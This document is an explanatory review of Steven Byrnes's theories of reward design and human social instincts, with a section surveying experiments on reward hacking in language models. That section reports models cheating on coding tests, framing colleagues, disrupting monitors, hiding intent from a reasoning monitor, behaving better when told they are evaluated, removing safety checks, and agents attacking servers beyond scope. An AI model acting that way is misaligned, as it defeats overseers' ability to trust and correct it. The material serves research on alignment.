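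Byrnes called the suggestion about generations a valid answer to what he had written, though he doubts the plan for other reasons. In his revised text, he grants that good assistants might keep an agent from sliding gradually from flattery to manipulation and worse. He still thinks the agent would want to avoid getting caught, and that this desire would generalize. On the model above, Shah is right that an overseer can deter violations with far less than perfect detection, and Byrnes is right that deterrence can leave the desire in place.

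### Why today's chatbots mostly behave well

Developers have long used human feedback to train chatbots, and the chatbots don't seem to want to launch coups. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains this by attributing both their abilities and their good conduct largely to imitation of the human writing they learned to predict. Training on human feedback makes them more polite and, in his view, slightly less capable. If developers let this training change a model too much, it produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. He expects a more powerful learning algorithm with the same faulty reward to produce a capable agent with strange goals.

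He is less confident about reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. He acknowledges that models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he thinks more of this training would gradually weaken the good habits that models pick up from human text.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) extends the argument to artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Byrnes reasons that an AI can't found companies or invent new sciences by choosing actions at random, so it must have some way to find the right ones. One way is to imitate skilled people, which tends to carry over their decency. The other is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Such a search is ruthless unless somebody has found a way to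 prevent that. It turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to make happiness as probable as possible, by drugging people if necessary.

Byrnes thinks that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He therefore expects that either language models will fall short of superintelligence and another kind of AI will reach it, or developers will change language models until they too depend on consequentialism. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented science and industry in a comparable situation, starting with no textbooks. For the models to do the same, something would have to determine which new ideas they kept. He argues that only a process grounded in consequences could do this reliably for so long, and that human text would have less influence with every century.

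One commenter objected that such models might start with humanlike goals and keep them. This is a good objection, because humanity made its inventions through consequentialism without everyone becoming ruthless. Byrnes attributes human decency to innate social drives, which keep supplying rewards throughout a person's life. A model that got its decency from human text might have nothing comparable to maintain it. But whether the model stayed decent could depend a good deal on what developers designed later training to reward.

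Two days after the post, a reader offered Byrnes a different account of human honesty. Children like to see people smile and learn to please them. Other people are about as clever as they are, so trying to please them dishonestly tends to end in punishment. If that is right, developers could reward an AI for cooperation and genuine help, and wouldn't need a reward that depends on its thoughts. Byrnes pointed again to the prisoner, and to rebellious teenagers, who learn what they can get away with but don't learn to be honest with parents they hate. The reader suggested that failed escapes convince the prisoner that further attempts are hopeless. That belief would explain why he stays in his cell, but he would still want to escape. The reader's account also depends on the overseers being roughly as capable as the agent, and people might not keep up with AI for long.

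### Whether reward hacking spreads

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so no experiment tests the whole argument. Researchers have tested something close to its last step by letting language models learn to cheat at one task and then looking for misconduct elsewhere. They call the wider misconduct emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers had told the models about ways to cheat, through the prompt or synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. Outsiders couldn't repeat this on the same model because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or the details of its training.

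In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems. The problems had three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. When the researchers described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most settings. When the researchers instead taught them about the loopholes with about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

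The wider misconduct was patchy. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned about the loopholes from documents, with two training runs each:

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

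Some of this may not come from cheating. A 7B model that trained with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misconduct. The larger Olmo's overall misalignment score rose after it trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the descriptions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat while its misalignment score fell.

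Two side results from Golechha and colleagues bear on concealment. They told an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat that it was being evaluated. This reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did, as one would expect if models behave better when they think someone is checking. In other runs, models wrote an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated. This was more common when training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, though there were too few comparisons to be sure of the cause. The reward didn't penalise models for admitting to cheating, so misleading reasoning can evidently appear without any pressure to hide cheating.

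*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that varied the quality of detection directly by training two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader, which missed tampering with the tests, was cheating about 80% of the time by the end, while the copy with a strict grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a target. The strict grader's success supports Shah's view that oversight can be good enough. However, the experiment didn't test what the strictly graded model would do if it knew the grader was gone, which is the case Byrnes cares about.

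Inferring a finished model's rewards from its lies is also risky. Many users caught OpenAI's o3 lying after its release, and some called this reward hacking. Byrnes pointed out that a released model no longer receives rewards, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3's training rewarded lies. The training might have been impossible to cheat and still have made o3 ruthless about getting results.

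Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to testing whether a model will learn a rule with an exception. They rewarded the model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps of training, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in maths form had risen from 8% to 82%, while its rate for plain requests had hardly changed. A preference for simple rules did not prevent the model from learning the exception. But harmful answers rose only somewhat for requests written as code and barely at all for requests written as stories, so the study poorly supports the idea that small violations grow into large ones.

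The researchers then tried to protect the model by first training it on a short constitution, with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. This slowed the change without stopping it. The protected models gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths requests after 60 steps, and after 120 they did so about as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon".

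In a separate test, training in coding environments with loopholes raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may have contributed to incidents in 2026, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of the company Hugging Face. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so in that respect at least they hadn't concealed it.

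Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, provide the most direct evidence on concealment. They found that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions. When they trained the model against the monitor that read its reasoning, penalising visible bad intent, it learned to hide that intent. Written reasoning counts as behaviour by Byrnes's standard, so this is a small case of the concealment he predicts.

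## How a fixed reward circuit could read learned thoughts

A reward function can respond to a thought only if something detects the thought. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's innate circuits detect such thoughts, even though genes build those circuits before the person has had any of the thoughts.

### Why genes cannot point to a concept

Suppose you realise from a friend's text message that she is sad. Some pattern of activity in your cortex now represents that idea. If the cortex learns from scratch, your genes could not have specified which neurons would make up the pattern, and your brother might have the same thought with quite different neurons. Yet the thought is unpleasant for both of you, and Byrnes attributes the unpleasantness to an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

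Faces and spiders are easier for a fixed circuit to detect than sad news is. Every face puts much the same arrangement of dark patches on the retina, and the connections from the retina to the brainstem are much alike in everyone, so genes can specify a circuit that responds to that arrangement. Sad news has no common sensory pattern, since it can come as a text message or as an empty chair at a party.

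In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised March 2025), a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a system get connected to what they stand for. His example is an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks he is stupid. The genome can't specify which neurons should connect to an innate circuit for feeling slighted. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that corrects its errors.

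Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution, in which case the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists could readily accept that, since genes could then connect an innate friendship module directly to the circuits for pleasure and distress.

### The short-term predictor

His own solution is to put a short-term predictor, which he calls a "Thought Assessor" in some posts, between the cortex and each innate circuit. Salivation shows how it would work:

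1. A small child bites into a cracker for the first time. Receptors on the tongue detect food, and an innate circuit makes the child's mouth water.
2. The innate circuit also sends a signal to the predictor, which serves as a label for what was going on in the cortex a moment earlier (0.3 seconds, in Byrnes's example).
3. The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever concepts were active at that moment, such as "cracker" and "in my hand".
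4. The next time the child holds a cracker, those concepts activate the predictor. Its output goes down to the innate circuit, and the child's mouth waters before the cracker reaches it.

The genome only has to specify the connections from the predictor to the innate circuit and back, not which neurons will come to mean "cracker".

Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula, but the simplest predictor would add up the activity x of each concept, multiplied by a weight w:

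p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each weight then changes in proportion to the error and to how active its concept was:

w becomes w + α(y − p)x

Here y is the innate circuit's signal a moment later, and α is a learning rate, as in the temporal-difference update.

When the innate circuit has direct evidence about food, it produces the reaction that fits the evidence, regardless of the predictor's output. Byrnes calls this override mode. The rest of the time, the circuit is in defer-to-predictor mode, and the predictor's output becomes the reaction.

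| | Override mode | Defer-to-predictor mode |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Food in the mouth, or a long wait with no food | None either way |
| What sets the reaction | The innate circuit | The predictor |
| Label for the predictor | The innate circuit's signal | The predictor's own output |
| Learning | Corrects the predictor | No correction while the thought stays the same |

An override can also stop a reaction. If the child's mouth has been watering for several minutes and no food has come, the innate circuit stops the salivation, and the predictor learns to make a lower prediction.

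If the thought changes while the circuit is in defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's new output becomes the label for its previous one. This is a form of temporal-difference learning that predicts salivation instead of reward. Over time, it trains the predictor to output the value of the next override as soon as there is any sign of it.

As with the charging robot, temporal-difference learning usually works back from an outcome by only one step per run. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a holiday a month away is about 8.6 million steps off, so learning to predict it from that far back would take about 8.6 million holidays. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this problem because its concepts stay active across many steps. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch may be enough to link that idea with salivation.

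Byrnes believes the brain's value function works in the same way. A man feels cold and thinks of putting on a sweater that he keeps upstairs. The 30-second climb isn't pleasant, but the predictor's guess that the plan is good keeps him going. When he puts the sweater on, the warmth produces an override. Here, value is an estimate of the next override, whereas in textbooks it is an estimate of the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes argues that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He doesn't think much depends on which definition of value is used, though.

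This is a toy model. Byrnes says that he has only run through it in his head, not simulated it, and that the real switch between modes is probably more like an adjustable weighted average. He thinks the brain has dozens or hundreds of these predictors in the amygdala and some neighbouring areas, for reactions such as goosebumps and the release of stress hormones, and that dopamine neurons carry the labels. In a finding that fits this view, Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) reported that two small groups of amygdala cells, distinct from the embryo onwards, became active in very different circumstances and connected to different targets. Byrnes says he has no very solid evidence either way. He has revised the anatomy several times since 2022, and stopped citing one experiment after Nathaniel Daw convinced him that it had another explanation.

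### The spider under the sofa

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the predictor's position matters. A big spider nearby is a threat whether or not you are looking at it. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one you have reason to believe is under the sofa, because the hidden spider gives the detector nothing to respond to. However, thinking about the hidden spider involves many of the same concepts as seeing it.

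If an agent gets a reward of −1 whenever a spider is in view and 0 otherwise, its value function can generalize from visible spiders to hidden ones, so the agent will at first dread a hidden spider. Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward because it happens after the reward function has produced its signal.

The dread doesn't last. Suppose two concepts are active when the spider is in view, "spider nearby" and "I can see it", and the agent's value estimate is the sum of their weights. After many sightings each weight is −0.5. When the agent closes its eyes, only "spider nearby" stays active, so the agent expects −0.5, but the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of "spider nearby" moves to −0.45, and after ten such moments it is about −0.17. Later sightings push the total back towards −1, but the two weights share each correction, and every spell with closed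 eyes moves "spider nearby" back towards 0. Eventually "I can see it" has a weight of −1 and "spider nearby" has a weight of 0, so the agent has learned that it can avoid the negative reward by closing its eyes.

A second agent has the same detector and also a short-term predictor for fear. Its reward function subtracts the current level of fear. Each sighting triggers fear at a level of 1 and gives the predictor a training label of 1, so "spider nearby" and "I can see it" each get a weight of 0.5. When this agent closes its eyes, the detector no longer detects the spider, and the circuit uses the predictor's output instead. The fear drops to 0.5, and the agent gets a reward of −0.5. Its value function predicted −0.5, so there is no error and nothing is unlearned. Closing its eyes helps a little, but to get rid of the fear, the agent has to do something about the spider or manage to stop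 thinking about it. The generalization here happens upstream of the reward, because the predictor extends the fear from the visible spider to the hidden one before the reward function computes the reward. The value function therefore keeps getting real rewards for a thought.

The fear predictor could be seen as another value function, and it avoids the same mistake only if the innate circuit treats the absence of a visible spider as no evidence. If the circuit instead treated an empty view as a label of 0, the weight of "spider nearby" in the predictor would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 and keep falling. Byrnes's theory therefore also needs rules about when a predictor may learn.

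### A simple kind of interpretability

The short-term predictor does much the same job as a probe, a classifier trained on a network's activations, except that its labels come from an innate detector instead of from researchers. Byrnes therefore says that human social drives use a rudimentary form of interpretability. He proposes, for example, that one such predictor responds to the thought of another person.

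The same probe can be used to monitor an AI's thoughts or to help shape its motives. Suppose a developer trained one to respond to any thought about dogs. The developer could display its output on a screen to see when the AI was thinking about dogs, or add the output to the reward, which would lead the AI to like thinking about them.

Innate circuits can also combine several predictions by a fixed rule. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might produce a toddler's fear of strangers, as an exercise rather than a firm claim. When the brainstem detects an adult nearby, it triggers fear unless the predictors signal comfort and safety strongly enough. At the first meeting they signal neither, so the child is scared, and the predictors learn to predict fear. If the stranger stays, brings a toy and does no harm, other innate circuits eventually calm the child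 down, and the predictors learn from that too. By the next visit they signal safety, so under the same rule the child is relaxed from the start.

The brain's method is crude because a predictor outputs only a single number. The method also gives credit to whatever thought is active at the time. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to feel good about hard work or about the lucky underwear they were wearing, depending on which they were thinking about.

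A more serious worry, raised by a reader in the comments, is that learned representations may change as the agent keeps learning. A predictor trained on the old pattern for "mother" would then become less accurate. Byrnes thinks brains may not have this problem, because new learning overwrites old learning less in brains than in artificial networks. If they do have it, he is sceptical of a direct fix, because there would be no independent way to check whether the predictor was still right. One could retrain the predictor by treating every identification above 95% confidence as certain, but he suspects it might drift until it responded to patterns in noise.

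Byrnes is also wary of relying on interpretability alone to make AI safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that a brain-like AGI would have millions of learned concepts, each of which might take careful study, and that they would keep changing as the system ran. A company that kept stopping its AI to check them would also lose to a less careful competitor. A short-term predictor avoids some of these problems because nobody has to understand the concepts, and it can keep learning while the system runs. But it needs reliable labels, which the innate detectors supply.

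### Evidence for innate detectors

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They moved simple pictures slowly in front of each baby and measured how far its eyes and head followed. The babies followed a drawing of a face further than one with the same features scrambled, and both further than a blank outline. Johnson and colleagues (1991) repeated the basic result and found that the preference declines in the second month. Morton and Johnson suggested that structures below the cortex first turn a baby's eyes towards faces, and that the cortex takes over once it has learned enough from them. Byrnes's theory requires a similar division of labour.

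Researchers disagree about what the newborns detect. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even if the patterns don't look like faces. Farroni and colleagues (2005) found that newborns preferred the upright arrangement when the features were dark on a light background, as eyes usually are, but not when the contrast was reversed. A general preference for top-heavy patterns wouldn't explain the effect of contrast.

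A crude detector may be good enough for Byrnes's purposes. If nearly every top-heavy pattern that a baby sees close up is a face, the detector's labels will mostly be right. Goslings seem to use a cruder one. In a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching, they become attached to a conspicuous object and follow it around. The object is almost always their mother, but without her they will follow a boot or a box. Byrnes, who says he knows little about geese, suggests that a simple visual detector labels the object as "mother", and that a predictor learns its exact appearance from those labels.

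Newborns have had at least a few minutes to learn, so Reid and colleagues (2017) tried to test 39 fetuses in the third trimester by shining patterns of three dots through the wall of the womb. The fetuses turned their heads towards the face-like arrangement 40 times and towards the inverted one 14 times. Other researchers have criticised the study's methods, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

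Raising animals without letting them see faces is a stronger test, but the results conflict. Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any faces for 6 to 24 months, and they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys whose keepers wore welding masks. These monkeys didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, which fits Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch. They also looked more at hands than at faces, which is harder to explain if monkeys have an innate face detector, unless the detector is too weak to produce a preference without real faces to learn from.

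Byrnes's account requires innate detectors to connect what a child recognises with innate reactions. One critic has suggested that these detectors may be largely vestigial in humans, since a child who grows up among people would learn to recognise them anyway. That may well be true of recognition, but recognising a person doesn't by itself make that person's feelings matter to the child.

### Fast responses to faces and snakes

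Some neuroscientists cite the speed of the brain's responses as evidence of innate detection. Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016) recorded from electrodes implanted in patients' amygdalas. Fearful faces produced a response after 74 milliseconds, well before the response to fear recorded in visual cortex. Happy faces, neutral faces and disturbing scenes didn't produce this early response. Le and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys pictures while recording from the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain. Of 91 neurons that responded to the pictures, about 40% responded most strongly to snakes, and the responses to snakes were also the fastest.

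Fast responses aren't necessarily innate, since an adult patient has had decades to learn what fear looks like. They don't necessarily bypass the cortex either. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010) argued that the cortex has several fast routes of its own and that the pulvinar works closely with the cortex.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested this in the superior colliculus, the part of the brainstem where Byrnes locates a simple image processor. In monkeys, its neurons responded more to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, and the researchers could use the neurons' activity to tell faces from objects with about 80% accuracy. But when they inactivated the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the responses almost disappeared. This complicates a theory in which the brainstem supplies labels and the cortex learns from them, because the labels seem to depend on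 the cortex. The theory could still be right if the dependence develops after birth, or if the early visual cortex does little more than pass on the image.

It is also unclear what an innate detector for spiders or snakes triggers. Hoehl and colleagues (2017) found that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at pictures of flowers, which is a sign of arousal but not necessarily of fear. Cook and Mineka (1989) played videos to laboratory-raised monkeys that initially showed no fear of snakes. They edited the videos so that a terrified monkey seemed to be looking at either a toy snake or flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

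The monkeys' genes seem to have made snakes easy to fear without making them frightening from the start. Byrnes's spider example may therefore be too simple, because it assumes a detector that produces displeasure immediately. But his framework allows for the alternative. In the comments on *The short-term predictor*, he considers a predictor that starts life with some connections already set and improves with experience. He mentions a possible case in fruit flies, where Li and colleagues (2020) found output neurons that receive both the usual scrambled mixture of signals and more direct signals from elsewhere in the brain.

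### Innate reactions to learned signals

The evidence that learned signals can trigger innate reactions is much stronger. If a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock to its feet, it will soon freeze at the tone alone, and its blood pressure will rise. LeDoux and colleagues (1988) damaged different areas that receive signals from the amygdala in rats that had learned this. Damage to part of the hypothalamus reduced the rise in blood pressure but not the freezing, while damage to a region of the midbrain did the opposite. This fits the idea that a learning area sends separate signals to separate innate circuits.

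Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether rats learn only that a signal is good or bad. A lever came out of the wall, and a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which had never happened to them. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they hadn't tasted the salt again.

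A single learned value would have stayed negative until the rats had tried the salt in their new condition. If a predictor instead signals "salt is coming", a fixed circuit can combine that signal with the body's need for sodium and make it repulsive one day and attractive the next. Byrnes cites this experiment in support of his theory, but it also fits other theories, such as one in which the rat's world model predicts the taste and another part of the brain evaluates it.

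However, the tone and the lever were physically present, and Byrnes's theory concerns thoughts. Phelps and colleagues (2001) came closer to testing thoughts by telling people that they might get a shock while a square of a certain colour was on the screen, though nobody got one. The threatening colour still made people sweat and increased activity in the left amygdala, so an idea they had only been told about was enough to trigger part of the fear response.

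Laeng and Sulutvedt (2014) asked people to look at a plain grey screen and imagine a sunny sky or a dark room. Their pupils narrowed for the sky and widened for the room, although people can't narrow their pupils at will. A predictor trained by years of real light would have this effect, but so would a visual system that partly recreates the image of a bright sky and sends it through the ordinary light reflex. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

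## How a brain could register what another person feels

When a friend stubs her toe, you may wince, even though no receptor in your body responds to her pain. Steven Byrnes thinks an innate circuit produces the displeasure behind that wince. If so, the circuit has to receive information that someone is in pain and that this person isn't you.

Byrnes had been stuck on this problem since 2019, and says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it. He published his answer in 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he last revised in May 2026. He is sure about the innate detectors and short-term predictors it relies on, and fairly confident about the role he gives attention. He regards the social circuits he builds from these parts as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

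### Noticing that someone is there

Suppose your friend Anna stubs her toe on a table leg in your kitchen and cries out. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to her voice, face and movements. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviours, such as mating and parenting, that they direct only at their own species. The detectors are crude, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he suggests that appealing animals trigger them in humans too.

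Any of these detectors can trigger the person flag, a single innate signal that Byrnes places somewhere in the hypothalamus or brainstem. He first called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). In April 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex" because he now saw it as a fast, involuntary change of attention, like the startle reflex, rather than a lasting state. It might fire once a second or more during a conversation.

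A short-term predictor extends the flag to people who aren't there. It learns from the times the flag fires in Anna's presence, and eventually the thought of her alone sets off the flag. As with the spider under the sofa, this works only if the innate circuit doesn't treat an empty room as evidence that no one is there.

A reader objected that such a predictor would learn far too much. Someone who saw a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement would come to fear the basement, the bike and the clothes they had on. Byrnes first replied that attention moves about ten times a second and that the spider captures it, so few other concepts are active when the learning happens. The reader pointed out that anyone looking at the spider would also be looking at the bike. Byrnes conceded this and now accepts that the person learns to fear exercise bikes, but too weakly to notice unless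 spiders keep jumping out of them. By the same reasoning, Anna's coat on a hook might trigger the person flag very slightly.

### Labelling one's own feelings

The brain also needs some way to recognise the concept of pain. Interoception is the sense of the body's own condition, and Byrnes counts pain and temperature as part of it. He thinks the cortex learns to predict these signals just as it learns to predict sights and sounds, and forms concepts of feelings in the process. An innate circuit can't tell in advance which of these concepts represents pain.

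Byrnes proposes that a brain could register what another person feels using a short-term predictor called the "interoceptive concept finder". Its inputs are the cortex's concepts of feelings, and its training label is the innate signal for actual pain. After enough painful experiences, it responds to whichever concept accompanies pain.

The predictor must learn only at certain times, though. Someone reading about a hero in a rage has the concept of rage in mind, but may be calm. If the predictor updated at that moment, it would learn that thinking about rage is a poor sign of feeling it. Byrnes therefore suggests that the predictor's learning rate is zero except when people are paying attention to their own bodies. The rest of the time, it still produces outputs.

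The simple predictor from before, p = wx, illustrates what this protects. Suppose your own injuries have raised the weight w from the concept "pain" to 1, and the sight of Anna's accident activates that concept at a strength of 0.4. The predictor outputs 0.4, while the signal for your own pain is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, w would fall to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.984. After 43 such accidents, w would have halved, unless your own injuries had restored it in the meantime. With a learning rate of zero, w would stay at 1.

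Byrnes named this predictor in May 2026, but he had already described how it works. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* used the example of a spider interrupting a daydream about Taylor Swift to explain the changing learning rate. He later found that his description of this example was partly wrong and confused even him when he reread it.

### A brief simulation of her pain

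When people pay attention to what they see, their visual concepts have to fit the signals from their eyes. Those concepts can represent something else during a daydream, so a person can picture a dress while looking at a swamp. Byrnes thinks feelings work the same way. While people attend to their bodies, their concept of pain is active only if they are in pain.

In his account, the person flag briefly draws your attention away from your body's signals, so your concepts of feelings can reflect whatever else you are thinking about. Here that is Anna, because her cry has just turned your eyes and thoughts towards her. You know from your own accidents that a stubbed toe hurts and that people in pain cry out. You learned that association by starting from the pain, but it also works in reverse, so her cry weakly activates your concept of pain. The predictor that learned to recognise your own pain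 then responds to that concept.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second, and he admits that "simulation" may be too strong a word. A learned association between what you see and the concept of pain is enough, so you don't have to imagine being Anna. He also warns against relying on introspection here, since people rarely notice such short gaps in their attention.

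The next component is a gate that opens only while the person flag is active. When the gate is open, the innate circuits beyond it treat the predictor's output as another person's feeling. The circuit distinguishes "she feels this" from "I feel this" by the signal's timing, not its content. Signals from your own injuries reach the brainstem separately, through the nerves, so the circuit doesn't need the predictor to detect them.

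The signal doesn't identify Anna either. The circuit relies on you paying attention to one person at a time, which could lead to errors. Byrnes describes a possible error in a similar circuit, which would make it rewarding when other people submit to you. If a bully were threatening both you and a friend, the circuit might wrongly reward you when you noticed your friend submitting. He suggests that your own fear could block the circuit.

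According to Byrnes, the only information about another person's mind that your innate circuits can use is what that person feels. If Anna is looking at a saxophone, your cortex can work out what she sees, but your innate circuits can't use that information because the genome doesn't encode a concept of saxophones. They can use a signal for pain or bodily arousal. The theory therefore implies that social instincts respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what they see or believe. Byrnes thinks this fits everyday experience.

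### From her pain to your displeasure

Registering Anna's pain isn't the same as minding it. A torturer also has to know what hurts. Byrnes adds two further components, an innate setting for friend or enemy and the brain's level of arousal. He gives no formula, but a simple one fits his description:

r = g × f × a × p

Here g is 1 if the person flag is active and 0 otherwise. The friend-or-enemy setting f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The arousal level is a, and p is the other person's apparent feeling, which is negative for displeasure. With invented numbers, it gives these rewards:

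| Situation | g | f | a | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna stubs her toe in front of you | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.32 |
| You remember it the next day | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| An enemy stubs his toe in front of you | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.20 |

The same circuit can therefore produce compassion or spite, depending on the sign of f. A slightly negative f means dislike, and Byrnes thinks an extremely negative one means that the person should be attacked at once. He expects f to come from two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness do. Other social instincts presumably influence it too. Good feelings while you are thinking about someone may move f towards "friend", whatever caused them. For example, Anna may have become a friend because she gave you lunch when you were hungry.

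Arousal here means a momentary jump in alertness, which Byrnes attributes to the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. He added arousal to the formula because people react more strongly to some friends than to others. For example, he feels equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, but his boss's moods affect him more because more depends on them. In the formula, doubling arousal (a) doubles the reward. Byrnes thinks the real relationship is more complicated, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

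The next day, you are alone at your desk and remember the accident. No detector responds, because Anna isn't there, but the thought of her sets off the person flag through the predictor. The flag draws attention away from your own body, the memory of her cry activates the concept of pain, and the open gate lets the signal through. You get a reward of −0.08 from the thought alone. If you then think of moving the table, you may imagine Anna walking past it unhurt, which is more pleasant and so gives you a reason to move it, even if she never finds out. Byrnes derives sympathy, the wish for approval and their hostile counterparts from this circuit in *Social drives 1* (2025) and its sequel.

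### Objections to the circuit

One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for a predictor to respond to both. He argued that an emotion is a peculiar experience that no description can convey. Byrnes replied that many visual patterns are also hard to describe, yet people still learn to associate other things with them. His account only requires the two thoughts to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" both involve the concept of juggling.

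The reader then asked why people don't exploit the circuit by persuading themselves that everyone around them is happy. Byrnes answered that people can't choose their beliefs so freely. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can't simply think that she's happy, although people do sometimes deceive themselves in more roundabout ways. But the wish to believe that Sally is happy also contains the concept of happiness, and a crude predictor might respond to that. Byrnes doesn't think this overlap is the right kind. He declined to explain why, because that would mean discussing details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to make public, so readers can't check this part of his theory.

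The same reader suggested a simpler mechanism, in which innate circuits detect emotions directly from faces, perhaps even from expressions too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that people quickly become aware of anything that triggers a strong innate reaction, such as a ball flying at their face, yet most never learn to spot these brief expressions. These points about faces are reasonable, but they don't rule out an innate reaction to the sound of a cry.

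### Mirror neurons and shared states

The best-known rival explanation began with the discovery of neurons in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped a peanut and when it saw someone else grasp one. According to *The social brain*, a 2010 review, many took these "mirror neurons" as a possible basis for empathy because seeing an action seems to activate the observer's own machinery for performing it. The review adds that nobody had yet definitively identified such neurons in humans.

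Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal's perception-action model, published in 2002, applies the idea to emotion. They proposed that paying attention to another person's state automatically activates your own representations of that state, which produce matching reactions in your body unless something inhibits them. Anna's pain would then be unpleasant to you because you would feel a weak form of it yourself.

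Byrnes agrees that the representations overlap, and his circuit depends on it. But in the perception-action model the observer's feeling resembles the other person's by default, whereas in his circuit an innate rule determines how the observer reacts to that person's feeling. One reader wrote that when he turns around a losing strategy game, he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay and laughs with glee. When he is beating someone who is trying hard, he feels a little sorry for them, which isn't what they are feeling either. He thinks a more accurate simulation of the opponent wouldn't change these reactions. The perception-action model would need an addition to explain the glee, though it allows for inhibition and wasn't meant to describe every reaction to other people.

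*The social brain* also reports that just knowing someone is in pain can produce an emotional response. Any theory that depends on seeing a face or a movement has trouble explaining this. Byrnes's circuit explains it easily because the concept of pain doesn't have to come from the senses, but the perception-action model can also allow for imagined states.

### Whether empathy comes free

In 2023 Beren Millidge argued that empathy needs no special mechanism. The brain has to learn which of its many internal states are good or bad, and it can't try them all, so it generalizes from those it has experienced. If the cortex represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, the brain will generalize the value it learned for the first to the second. Even a purely selfish reward function would then produce some empathy by mistake. Millidge thinks evolution has since adjusted this tendency,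 often reducing it, for instance towards rivals.

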